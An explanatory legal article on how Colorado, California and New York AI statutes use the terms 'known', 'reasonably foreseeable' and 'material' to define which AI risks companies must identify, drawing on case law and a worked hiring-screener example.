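# Known, foreseeable and material risks: how US state AI laws say which risks companies must identify

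## What do the words "known", "foreseeable" and "material" mean in law?

Colorado, California and New York have passed laws that require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to look for, document or disclose certain risks. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Colorado Act) became law on May 17, 2024 and concerns discrimination by AI systems. Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Colorado Act), dated May 14, 2026, repeals and replaces it from January 1, 2027. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026 and concerns catastrophes that the most powerful models could cause. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) also concerns these catastrophes. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

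A law requires companies to identify fewer risks if it covers "known" risks than if it covers "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and fewer still if the risks must be "material". For decades, judges have debated what these words mean in cases about pensions, barge accidents, asbestos and mergers. Those decisions don't settle what the words mean in an AI statute, but lawyers on both sides are likely to start from them.

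### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A person has actual knowledge of a fact only once they are aware of it. Judges can take this very literally, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012, and the managers of the company's retirement plans put part of the money into hedge funds and private equity. They disclosed this in emails to him and on a website that he visited repeatedly. In October 2015 he sued them for imprudent investment. The federal pensions statute gives a plaintiff six years from the breach to sue, but only three from the day he has "actual knowledge" of it, and more than three years had passed since the disclosures. Sulyma testified that he did not remember reading them. The Court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily know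 what is in a document that he received but did not read.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that courts attribute to someone who lacked it but would have had it with reasonable diligence. Sulyma would very probably have lost under that standard, since he could have reached the information in a few clicks, but the statute required "actual knowledge". SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, notes that the justices contrasted this time limit with others in the same statute, where Congress had expressly covered what a plaintiff should have learned. A law that says only "known" therefore leaves slightly more room to argue that it includes constructive knowledge. But where a law says "known or reasonably foreseeable", "known" can hardly include what a company merely ought to have known, because "reasonably foreseeable" would then add nothing.

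Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If its engineers test the software and see that it marks down people over fifty, the company has actual knowledge of the risk. If nobody ran the test, but any careful vendor would have, the company has only constructive knowledge, and a duty limited to known risks does not cover the risk.

Courts often treat a company as knowing a fact if it deliberately avoided learning it, for example by skipping a test because it feared the result. This is called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Both requirements concern what the defendant actually thought and did, so negligence and recklessness are not enough. 271 Patent Blog's *SCOTUS* (2011) reported that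 the justices rejected "deliberate indifference" as too weak a test, yet still found the evidence against the defendant sufficient. The doctrine would cover an engineer at the software company who writes that the age test will probably come out badly and cancels it for that reason, but not a company that carelessly never considered age.

Statutes may differ on whether wilful blindness counts as knowledge. In *Sulyma*, the justices left the question open for the pensions law. Defendants can still argue that wilful blindness supports a finding of actual knowledge, and they can also prove the plaintiff's awareness by inference from the circumstances. A state that sues under a "known risks" provision could try both arguments.

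### Foreseeability and reasonable care

The word "foreseeable" is most closely associated with negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. Under section 3, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, a person who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances" is negligent. The section's three main factors for deciding this are how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome the precautions against it were.

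Zipursky (2009), a critic of parts of the Restatement, observes that section 3 uses the adjective "foreseeable" twice, once for the likelihood of harm and once for its severity. Both are judged by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have estimated before the event, even if the defendant never thought about the danger. Harm can be foreseeable without being probable. For example, a fire in a well-run warehouse is unlikely in any given year but still foreseeable.

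Zipursky notes that foreseeability also comes up at two other points in negligence law. Courts consider it when they decide duty (whether the defendant owed the injured person any care) and proximate cause (whether the harm was close enough to the careless act for the defendant to be liable). An AI statute normally specifies who owes a duty and to whom, so the remaining question is usually the one in section 3, whether the company took enough care.

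The classic method for answering it comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug crew in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, which then broke adrift with five others, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Had he been aboard he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L:

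B < P × L

Hand found it "not beyond reasonable expectation" that work in a crowded wartime harbor might be done carelessly. The owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. Because it did not, it had to bear part of the loss.

The same arithmetic applies to the hiring software. Suppose the program has a 3% chance each year of wrongly rejecting older applicants on a large scale, causing $4 million in harm. Testing it and making the resulting repairs would lower the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by 0.02 × $4 million = $80,000. A reasonable company would pay $30,000 for this precaution but may decline to pay $200,000. If ten times as many employers used the software and the possible harm rose to $40 million, the benefit would be $800,000, and even the $200,000 precaution would be worth paying for.

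Which costs belong in B is open to dispute. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 worth of risk. On the traditional definition, failing to slow down is unreasonable. If the bus is carrying doctors whose late arrival at the hospital would cost patients about $480, the full social cost of slowing down is $530, more than the benefit. The traditional definition leaves out the cost to patients, so the driver is still liable. A developer that delays a useful medical model for another month of testing is in a similar position. Some torts scholars go further and regard the whole cost-benefit method as a distortion of the older reasonable person standard, and Hand himself introduced his algebra with the word "possibly".

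Foreseeability determines which risks a company must consider, while the burden of precaution helps determine what it must do about them. A company may therefore foresee a risk and reasonably decide to accept it without being negligent. If an AI statute requires the company to disclose every foreseeable risk, it must still disclose that one. Looking for risks also costs money, so a duty of reasonable care does not require every conceivable test, only those whose cost is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

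### Known or knowable

In product-liability cases, mostly suits over missing warnings, courts have considered at length how much science a company must know before they can call a risk foreseeable.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a majority of the California Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known, or was knowable from the best scientific and medical knowledge generally recognized when it made and distributed the product. Under strict liability, a plaintiff need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, had sued asbestos manufacturers in 1984, saying that he fell ill from insulation that other men were installing and removing near him. The ruling allowed the manufacturers to offer evidence that even the leading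 scientists of the day could not have known that asbestos was dangerous in the concentrations concerned.

The majority's main reason was practical. It asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" Holding manufacturers liable anyway, it reasoned, would make them insurers of everyone who used their products. The judges also worried that if the mere presence of a warning were enough to escape liability, companies would print warnings so broad as to be useless. They drew, too, on an earlier case about prescription drugs, in which the court had feared that liability for risks discovered later would discourage companies from developing new products.

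A duty to warn of "knowable" risks can be stricter than negligence. The *Anderson* majority gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradict the findings of other scientists. A reasonably prudent company might trust its own results and decide not to warn, and it might then escape liability in negligence. Under the *Anderson* test, that trust would not excuse it, because the standard is what the scientific community knew. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in part, thought that in practice this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since both negligence and the *Anderson* test require that the defendant knew of the risk or should have known. Mosk later wrote the opinion in *Carlin v. Superior Court*, where the California Supreme Court allowed a similar claim against a drug manufacturer over dangers that were "known or reasonably scientifically knowable".

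The difference could matter to an AI developer. If several university groups published a technique that makes chat models give out dangerous instructions, and others confirmed it, the risk would be knowable to every developer, including one whose own tests found nothing. That developer could still cite its tests in its defense under the reasonable-company standard, but not under the *Anderson* standard. If instead one company held the best evidence and had not published it, its competitors could argue that the risk was not generally recognized. The company itself would have actual knowledge of the risk, so the difference between the standards would not matter in its case.

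The state AI laws use the word "foreseeable" rather than "knowable", so negligence is the closer model and *Anderson* is an analogy. Its timing rule carries over most easily, because under either test a court should consider the information available to the company when it acted, not what an accident later revealed.

### Materiality

In law, a material fact is generally one that matters to a decision. Securities law explains most fully how much it must matter. The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before a vote. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five of its nominees on the board, and TSC's shareholders then had to vote on selling the company's assets to National. A shareholder complained that the statement left out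 important facts, including that National's president was chairman of TSC's board.

The lower court had defined a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" and shareholders would make worse decisions. They instead required a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The plaintiff need not prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would have been significant given the "total mix" of information available. The proxy statement had already disclosed the 34% stake and the nominees' positions at National, so the Court refused to hold the omission material as a matter of law. It added that the jury or the trial judge should usually make such judgments.

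That formula is harder to apply to events that may happen than to events that already have. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a merger that was still only a possibility. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks before its board accepted an offer in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that argument, along with the idea that investors cannot cope with uncertain news. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will happen against its magnitude if it does. Courts can judge the probability from signs such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, and the magnitude from the size of the companies and the premium on offer.

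Because the two factors work together, a large enough magnitude can make up for a small probability. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Possible event in the coming year | Probability | Loss if it happens | Probability × loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A fault forces a week of refunds | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Rejected applicants win a lawsuit | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
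| A model helps someone shut down a regional power grid | 0.1% | $2 billion | $2 million |

The least likely event has the largest expected loss, twenty times that of the refunds. Even if its probability were one in ten thousand, its expected loss would be $200,000, still twice that of the refunds. Multiplying simplifies what a court does, since the Court in *Basic* said to weigh probability and magnitude but gave no formula. It still helps explain why calling a risk "unlikely" is a weak response to a claim that the risk was material.

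A shortage of data does not by itself make a risk immaterial. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from a product are material only if they reveal a statistically significant increase in risk. According to Proskauer, a law firm, the Supreme Court declined to adopt a bright-line test and returned to the "total mix" test. AI presents a close parallel, because evidence about rare and severe failures of a new model will often consist of a few worrying test results and no meaningful statistics.

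None of this binds a judge reading SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The AI statutes do not expressly adopt the securities test, and it fits them imperfectly. In securities law, materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor deciding how to vote or whether to sell shares. Both AI laws refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe without specifying to whom it must be material. A court would have to choose whether that is a regulator, the public, or perhaps the developer deciding whether to release a model. The court might well still borrow the securities test's balance of probability and magnitude, since it is hard to think about a risk without considering them.

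"Material" can also refer to how much a tool contributes to a decision, rather than to the chance of a future harm. The 2026 Colorado Act applies to automated tools that "materially influence" certain decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a tool's output meets this test when it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

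### Where the word stands in the statute

The same word can have different effects depending on whether a state AI law uses it in a duty of care, a definition, a list of required disclosures, or an exception or defence.

The 2024 Colorado Act imposes a duty of care on developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions about people. Both must take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The words "known or reasonably foreseeable" define which risks a company must guard against, and "reasonable care" sets how much effort it must make. A company can be at fault for overlooking a foreseeable risk even if every document it published was accurate.

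SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both define a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster above a certain size. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that they share the definition. The definition affects every provision that uses the term. Under the New York law, the largest developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, summarize their assessments of it when they release a model, and send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of such risk from their internal use of models. If a court read "foreseeable" narrowly, all of these duties would cover fewer risks. A broad reading would make them cover more, but it would not by itself require developers to look for risks. Another provision would have to impose that duty.

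In a list of required disclosures, the adjective determines when an omission is a violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2026 Colorado Act requires developers to give deployers documentation of a tool's known harmful uses, its known limitations and risks, and the categories of its training data "to the extent known". A developer that has never found a particular flaw therefore does not have to list it. If the Act said "reasonably foreseeable" instead of "known", leaving the flaw out could be a violation, and the state could argue that a careful developer would have listed it.

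Knowledge can also determine whether an exception or defence applies, which may matter more than one line in a document. The 2026 Colorado Act excludes certain developers whose general-purpose tools or components end up in a covered decision-making system without their "actual knowledge". If such a developer learns that a bank is using its product to turn down loan applicants, it can lose the exclusion and become subject to the Act's duties. If constructive knowledge were enough to lose the exclusion, developers would have to monitor their customers. Because the Act requires actual knowledge, they have some reason not to ask how customers use their products, up to the point where not asking becomes wilful blindness.

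Knowledge also affects whether a company gets time to correct a violation. Before suing under Colorado's 2026 act, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct the violation, if correction is possible. The attorney general need not do this after showing that the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. A company that violated the act once through carelessness would still get the 60 days, until that right expires for all companies on January 1, 2030.

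## What risks did Colorado's 2024 AI Act tell companies to look for?

The 2024 Colorado Act covers one kind of risk, algorithmic discrimination. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, defines this as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include age, disability, race, religion, sex and some that discrimination laws list less often, such as limited English proficiency.

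The act does not define "unlawful", so a court would presumably look to other discrimination statutes for its meaning. If a tool turns down more women than men, the difference counts as algorithmic discrimination only when it breaks one of those laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, an early draft written for the Senate Judiciary Committee, covered any condition in which a system "materially increases the risk of" unlawful treatment or impact. Under that wording, companies would have had to guard against the risk that a system might make such treatment or impact more likely. The version the House considered, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), already had the narrower "results in".

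Most of the act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which make a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in making one. The decision must concern education, employment, lending or another financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system is a substantial factor if its output assists the decision and could change the outcome. A program that only ranks candidates for a human recruiter would therefore normally count as high-risk.

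The phrase "known or reasonably foreseeable" appears ten times in the act, and its effect varies by provision. Under the signed text, the duties would have begun on February 1, 2026, but legislators postponed that date and then replaced the act.

### The phrase in earlier privacy laws

The "reasonably foreseeable risk" half of the phrase comes from state privacy bills. Their drafters used it to define when a company must write a data protection assessment, a document that weighs the benefits of using people's data against the risks to those people.

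Washington's legislature considered such a bill in 2020. An early version would have required companies to assess every activity that involved personal data, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*. A later version, *2SSB 6281*, had a shorter list. Companies would always have had to assess targeted advertising, sales of data and the use of sensitive data. They would have had to assess profiling, the automated analysis of people's traits or behavior, only where it presented "a reasonably foreseeable risk" of certain harms. One of these was disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. So "reasonably foreseeable risk" began as a way to spare companies paperwork on harmless profiling. The Senate passed the bill 46 to 1, according to *Senate Bill Report SB 6281* (2020), but it never became law.

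Virginia enacted nearly the same words in 2021, but the Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments* section has "unlawful disparate impact" where Washington's bill had only "disparate impact". Colorado's privacy law also has "unlawful disparate impact", in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Data protection assessments*. Under the Colorado attorney general's rules for that law, the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, the term includes conduct that violates state or federal discrimination laws, which is close to the definition in the 2024 Colorado Act.

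A company that overlooks a foreseeable risk may fail to write an assessment that the privacy laws require. Under the 2024 Colorado Act, it may also fail in its duty to protect people from that risk. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-041* (2024), a children's data law from the same session with the same first sponsor, Senator Rodriguez, also combines an assessment requirement with a duty of care. It requires online services to use reasonable care to avoid a "heightened risk of harm to minors", which it defines as a reasonably foreseeable risk of listed harms.

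The AI act adds the word "known". As a result, if a company learns by chance of a flaw that no reasonable company would have foreseen, it must deal with the flaw from then on.

### What developers must look for

Section 6-1-1702(1) requires a developer to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, but only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. Suppose a vendor designs a résumé screener for warehouse jobs and licenses it for that purpose. The vendor must take reasonable care that the screener does not discriminate against warehouse applicants. If a landlord uses it to rank tenants, the vendor's duty does not cover any resulting discrimination, even if the vendor could easily have foreseen this use.

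The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* introduced this limit, which was not in the committee draft. "Intended and contracted uses" could mean only uses that are both intended and contracted, or uses that are either. If the vendor's salespeople also recommend the screener for choosing whom to promote, but the vendor's contracts mention only hiring, its duty would cover promotions only on the broader reading.

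A developer must also give its customers documents about the system, and their scope is different again:

- One document must disclose known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination that arise from the "intended uses". The word "contracted" does not appear here.
- A general statement must describe the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses" and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses". A vendor that could have foreseen a harmful use, but did not know that it was harmful, need not label it as such.
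- A third document must describe what the developer has done about known or reasonably foreseeable risks from the "reasonably foreseeable deployment" of the system.

If the vendor could foresee that some employers would use the screener for promotions, the third document must cover promotions, whatever the contracts provide. The House's version referred only to "the deployment". Under the final wording, developers don't have to describe measures against uses that nobody could have predicted. The provision also requires a developer only to describe the measures it "has taken", not to take any. A vendor that had done nothing about promotions could arguably comply by saying so. A careful employer would then know to test the screener before using it for promotions.

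The 2024 Colorado Act sets no level of detail for describing a foreseeable risk. The majority in *Anderson*, the California asbestos case, worried about warnings so broad as to be useless. The act offers some protection against them, because the vendor's documents must contain whatever else customers need to meet their own duties. A one-line warning that "this product may produce biased results" would hardly let an employer analyze how the screener might discriminate, or against whom. However, developers may withhold trade secrets, information that other laws protect and information whose disclosure would put their security at risk.

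Developers must document how they evaluated the system for "performance and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination" before offering it. This assumes that some evaluation took place, but no provision expressly orders them to test for discrimination. Any further obligation to look for risks comes from the duty of reasonable care. Comparing the pass rates of men and women takes little effort if the vendor has suitable data, and the possible harm is large. Under Judge Hand's formula, a vendor that skipped the comparison would struggle to defend that choice.

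### What deployers must look for

A deployer owes consumers the same reasonable care, but section 6-1-1703(1) does not limit this duty to intended or contracted uses. The landlord who repurposed the warehouse screener therefore owes this duty to prospective tenants, although the vendor does not. This makes sense because the landlord chose the new use and the vendor may not know about it.

Deployers also have a more explicit duty to look for risks. Each must run a risk management program that sets out the principles, processes and staff it uses to "identify, document, and mitigate" known or reasonably foreseeable risks. The program must be reasonable given the company's size and complexity, the systems it uses and the sensitivity and volume of the data, so a national hospital chain would have to do more than a furniture shop with sixty employees. The program must also take account of a recognized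 standard. The act names the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

The deployer must also complete an impact assessment for each system, or for a group of comparable systems, and repeat it at least once a year. In the assessment, the deployer must analyze whether using the system poses known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, what kind of discrimination this would be, and what the deployer has done about it. The assessment also covers the system's purpose, input data, performance measures, and monitoring after it goes into use.

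The assessment must include all this only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". The Senate floor amendment added these words to the committee draft. They help employers who buy software they cannot inspect. For example, an employer need not describe training data that the vendor keeps secret. But its own hiring records are available to it, and if these include applicants' sex, the employer could hardly leave out a difference in pass rates between men and women just because it had never calculated one. The words limit what the assessment must contain, but they don't limit the duty of care. A prosecutor could therefore accept that the assessment lacked some information and still argue that a careful employer would have asked the vendor for it before using the product.

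Another duty is not limited to foreseeable risks. At least once a year, a deployer must review each high-risk system "to ensure" that it "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". Reviewing only the risks a company had anticipated would not fulfill the provision's purpose, because it concerns the system's actual effects on people.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees does not have to run the program, do the assessment or yearly review, or publish a statement about risk management if, among other conditions, it does not train the system on its own data and uses it only as the developer intended. It still owes the duty of reasonable care.

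### Deliberate changes to a system

Developers and their customers often alter AI systems after sale. The act calls a deliberate change an "intentional and substantial modification" if it results in any "new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". The size of the change does not matter, so adding one input to the screener might count even though completely redesigning its menus probably would not. If the employer adds automated scoring of video interviews, that is a substantial modification, because a reasonable company would anticipate that the scoring could mark down applicants who have a speech impairment or limited English.

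An employer that makes this change becomes a developer as well as a deployer. It then owes the developer's duty of care, but it only has to write the developer's documents if it supplies the altered screener to an unaffiliated company. If the vendor makes the change instead, the vendor has 90 days to update its public statement on how it manages risks. The vendor's customers must complete a new impact assessment within 90 days of receiving access to the modified version. They must also state how closely their actual use has matched the vendor's intended use.

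Systems that continue to learn after sale are harder to classify. The act exempts changes that result from such learning if the deployer planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation includes them. For example, a screening tool that learns from managers' choices might gradually start to reject more women. If nobody planned for this change, the exemption would not apply, but the change may not count as a modification at all because nobody made it deliberately. The yearly review would then be the provision most likely to catch the problem.

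### Reports to the attorney general

A developer does not have to report a foreseeable risk, or even a known one, to the attorney general until one of two things happens. Either the developer discovers through its ongoing testing and analysis that a deployed system has caused algorithmic discrimination, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, or a deployer sends the developer a credible report that the system has caused it. The developer must then inform the attorney general and all known deployers without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days at the latest.

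A rejected applicant's complaint to the vendor or an academic's critical study does not start the 90 days, because neither the applicant nor the academic is a deployer. The complaint or study may still lead the vendor to run a test, and the result could start the 90 days.

Once the disclosure duty is triggered, the developer must disclose any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the system's intended uses, as well as the incident itself. A vendor that learns its screener has discriminated against women would also have to report a foreseeable risk of discrimination against older applicants. The official summary of the bill as introduced mentions foreseeable risks, but the committee draft limited the report to "known risks". The Senate floor amendment then restored the broader wording.

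Deployers have a narrower duty. They must notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system "has caused" algorithmic discrimination. They do not have to give notice if they find only that it is reasonably likely to have done so, and they do not have to list other risks.

Besides receiving these reports, the attorney general may demand a developer's documents, or a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments, and the company has 90 days to provide them. The public cannot obtain these materials under the state's open records law.

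### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The bill as introduced would also have let Colorado's district attorneys enforce it. For one year, it would have given companies 60 days to correct a violation, if possible, before either official could sue. The signed act has neither provision. People who have suffered discrimination cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

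A violation of the AI Act is an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The penalty is at most $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction involved counts separately, according to the copy of the penalty section that FindLaw, a legal reference site, published in January 2025. A later version on CounselStack, another such site, has the same figure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* (2019) raised the maximum from $2,000 to $20,000 and set a maximum of $50,000 for violations against an elderly person, which could apply to tools that discriminate by age.

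The total penalty depends more on how a court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If a vendor omits one foreseeable risk from one document, a court might count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $20,000. If the omission affected 1,000 applicants and the court counted a violation for each, the maximum would be $20 million. The AI act does not specify how to count violations for a faulty document.

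Companies have two main protections, which apply only when the attorney general sues. One is a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care if it complied with the section governing its role and any rules the attorney general issued. The state can still win by proving that the company was careless. The sensible reading is that developers earn the presumption by producing the required documents and public statements, and deployers earn it through the required program, assessments and notices. Read literally, the provision would be circular, because the section that a company must comply with includes the duty of reasonable care itself.

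Even on that reading, the presumption gives little help to a company that missed a risk. A developer's documents must list reasonably foreseeable risks. If the state shows that they omit one, it has also shown that the developer did not fully comply, so the presumption no longer applies. The presumption is more useful to a company that identified and disclosed a risk but took steps that later proved inadequate.

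The other protection is an affirmative defense, which the company must prove. It has to show that it discovered and cured the violation through user feedback that it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), or an internal review. It must also otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework. The wording is stricter than in the rules on deployers' programs, which mention NIST's framework "or" the ISO standard. The defense requires the NIST framework "and" the ISO standard, unless the company follows an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general designates.

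Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system solely to test it for discrimination does not commit algorithmic discrimination, even if the test version rejects every woman in the sample. But if the test reveals discrimination, the company has actual knowledge of it, must act on it and may have to disclose it. A vendor that avoids testing for this reason gains little, because its duty covers foreseeable risks whether or not it has confirmed them.

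### A hiring screener before and after testing

Suppose the vendor licenses its warehouse screener to an employer in Denver. Among 1,000 men who apply, 300 pass, or 30%. Among 1,000 women, 210 pass, or 21%. The ratio of the two rates is

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The usual test is the four-fifths guideline from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978, as the law firm NT Lakis recounts in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Agencies that follow the four-fifths guideline generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here 80% of the men's rate is 24%, so the screener would have had to pass 240 women to meet that threshold.

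The table sets out what each company would know, foresee and have to report at different stages.

| Stage | Known | Reasonably foreseeable | Reportable to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | Nothing specific to this screener | Bias against women, among other groups | Nothing |
| The vendor's test before the first sale gives 0.70 | The gap in the test data | A similar gap among real applicants | Nothing yet |
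| The vendor's test of live results gives 0.70 | The gap among real applicants | Continued harm, and related bias in similar jobs | By the vendor, if unlawful impact is reasonably likely |
| After a complaint, the employer confirms unlawful impact | Discrimination against actual applicants | Harm at other employers that use the screener | By the employer, and by the vendor once the employer sends it a credible report |

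Even before any test, the vendor could not plausibly argue that nobody would have expected sex bias. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the data behind automated hiring tools do not sufficiently reflect all workers, so the tools can shut out qualified people because of race, sex, ethnicity or disability. A careful vendor of hiring software would know of such warnings. The vendor must therefore take reasonable care against sex bias and disclose the risk to the employer, even though nobody has yet observed such bias in this product. The employer must address the risk in its impact assessment.

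A bad test result before the first sale turns the foreseeable risk into a known one. The vendor must tell its customers about the risk and describe how it evaluated the screener. If it sold the product with only a general remark about bias, the test result would be strong evidence against it. The vendor does not have to tell the attorney general, because nobody has deployed the system yet.

Once employers are using the screener, the same ratio can start the vendor's 90-day reporting period. But the vendor could object that a ratio of 0.70 only shows a difference, while the act requires a report only when *unlawful* impact has occurred or is reasonably likely. The objection has some force, because a low ratio is evidence of unlawful impact but doesn't prove it.

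Chance is one reason. If men and women were equally likely to pass, a gap as large as the one between 300 and 210 passes in groups of 1,000 would arise by chance about four times in a million. If only 100 of each sex applied, and 30 men and 21 women passed, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Three more women passing would raise the ratio to 0.80.

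The other reason is that employers may sometimes use a test that disadvantages a group. The National Law Review explains that, under the federal guidelines, an employer can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is nonetheless job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose the job is driving a forklift, and the screener gives points for a forklift license, which more of the male applicants have. The resulting gap may well be lawful. The employer has a much weaker defense if the screener instead gives points for an unbroken work history, which women who took time off to raise children are less likely to have, and this does not predict who will do the job well.

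The guidelines are in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq reports that the opinion would treat common selection procedures as presumptively lawful. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports former agency leaders' reply that the Supreme Court has long held that the government can enforce the disparate-impact provisions as written. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, and a Colorado court could still find the ratio informative. But if federal courts adopted the department's view, fewer gaps would be unlawful under federal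 law, and Colorado would have to rely more on its own discrimination statutes.

A rejected applicant's complaint does not by itself oblige the employer to report anything, because an allegation is not a discovery, but a careful employer would investigate. If the employer finds on March 1 that the screener has unlawfully disadvantaged women, it must notify the attorney general by May 30. If it also sends the vendor a credible report on March 1, the vendor has until May 30 to inform the attorney general and its other customers.

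The employer may also be able to use the affirmative defense. Suppose it had invited applicants to send feedback and removed the work-history score as a result, and the women's pass rate had then risen to 28%, for a ratio of 0.93. If it also followed the required risk framework, it would have a good case that it discovered and cured the violation itself. If it had ignored complaints until the attorney general demanded its records, it would find it much harder to show that its own feedback system or internal review had uncovered the problem.

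## Why did Colorado replace it in 2026 with a law about known risks?

Colorado repealed the 2024 Colorado Act before enforcing it against anyone. The governor had doubts when he signed it, technology companies lobbied to change it, and in April 2026 one of them sued with the federal government's support. The 2026 Colorado Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the duties to look for discrimination. Instead, developers must pass on what they know about their tools, and deployers must explain decisions to the people they turn down.

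### From signature to repeal

In a letter issued when he signed the 2024 Colorado Act, Governor Jared Polis worried about its effect on the state's technology industry. He also objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. His account of discrimination law was incomplete, since disparate-impact rules also cover unintended results. But under the act, a company could be at fault for a risk it had neither intended nor noticed if a careful company would have foreseen it.

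Industry soon proposed changes to the act. BSA, a software trade association, had drafted a marked-up version by December 2024. Senate Bill 25-318, which would have rewritten the act, failed in May 2025. According to StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, technology companies criticized the act's cost and its likely effect on innovation. Polis called a special session in August 2025, and lawmakers postponed the act's duties from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions. Another proposal, the Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act*, would have postponed them to October 1, 2026.

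Polis also set up a working group, which published a proposed framework on March 17, 2026. The framework would have removed many of the act's requirements and focused on transparency and notice, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). On May 1, legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189, which resembled the framework in some respects. The Senate passed the bill on May 7, and Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Rodriguez was the first sponsor of both the 2024 Colorado Act and its replacement.

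As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) already limited developer duties to "known" risks, and that wording did not change before Polis signed it. The working group's framework also came out before the lawsuit. So the lawsuit may explain why the legislature moved so fast, but the plan for a narrower law came before it.

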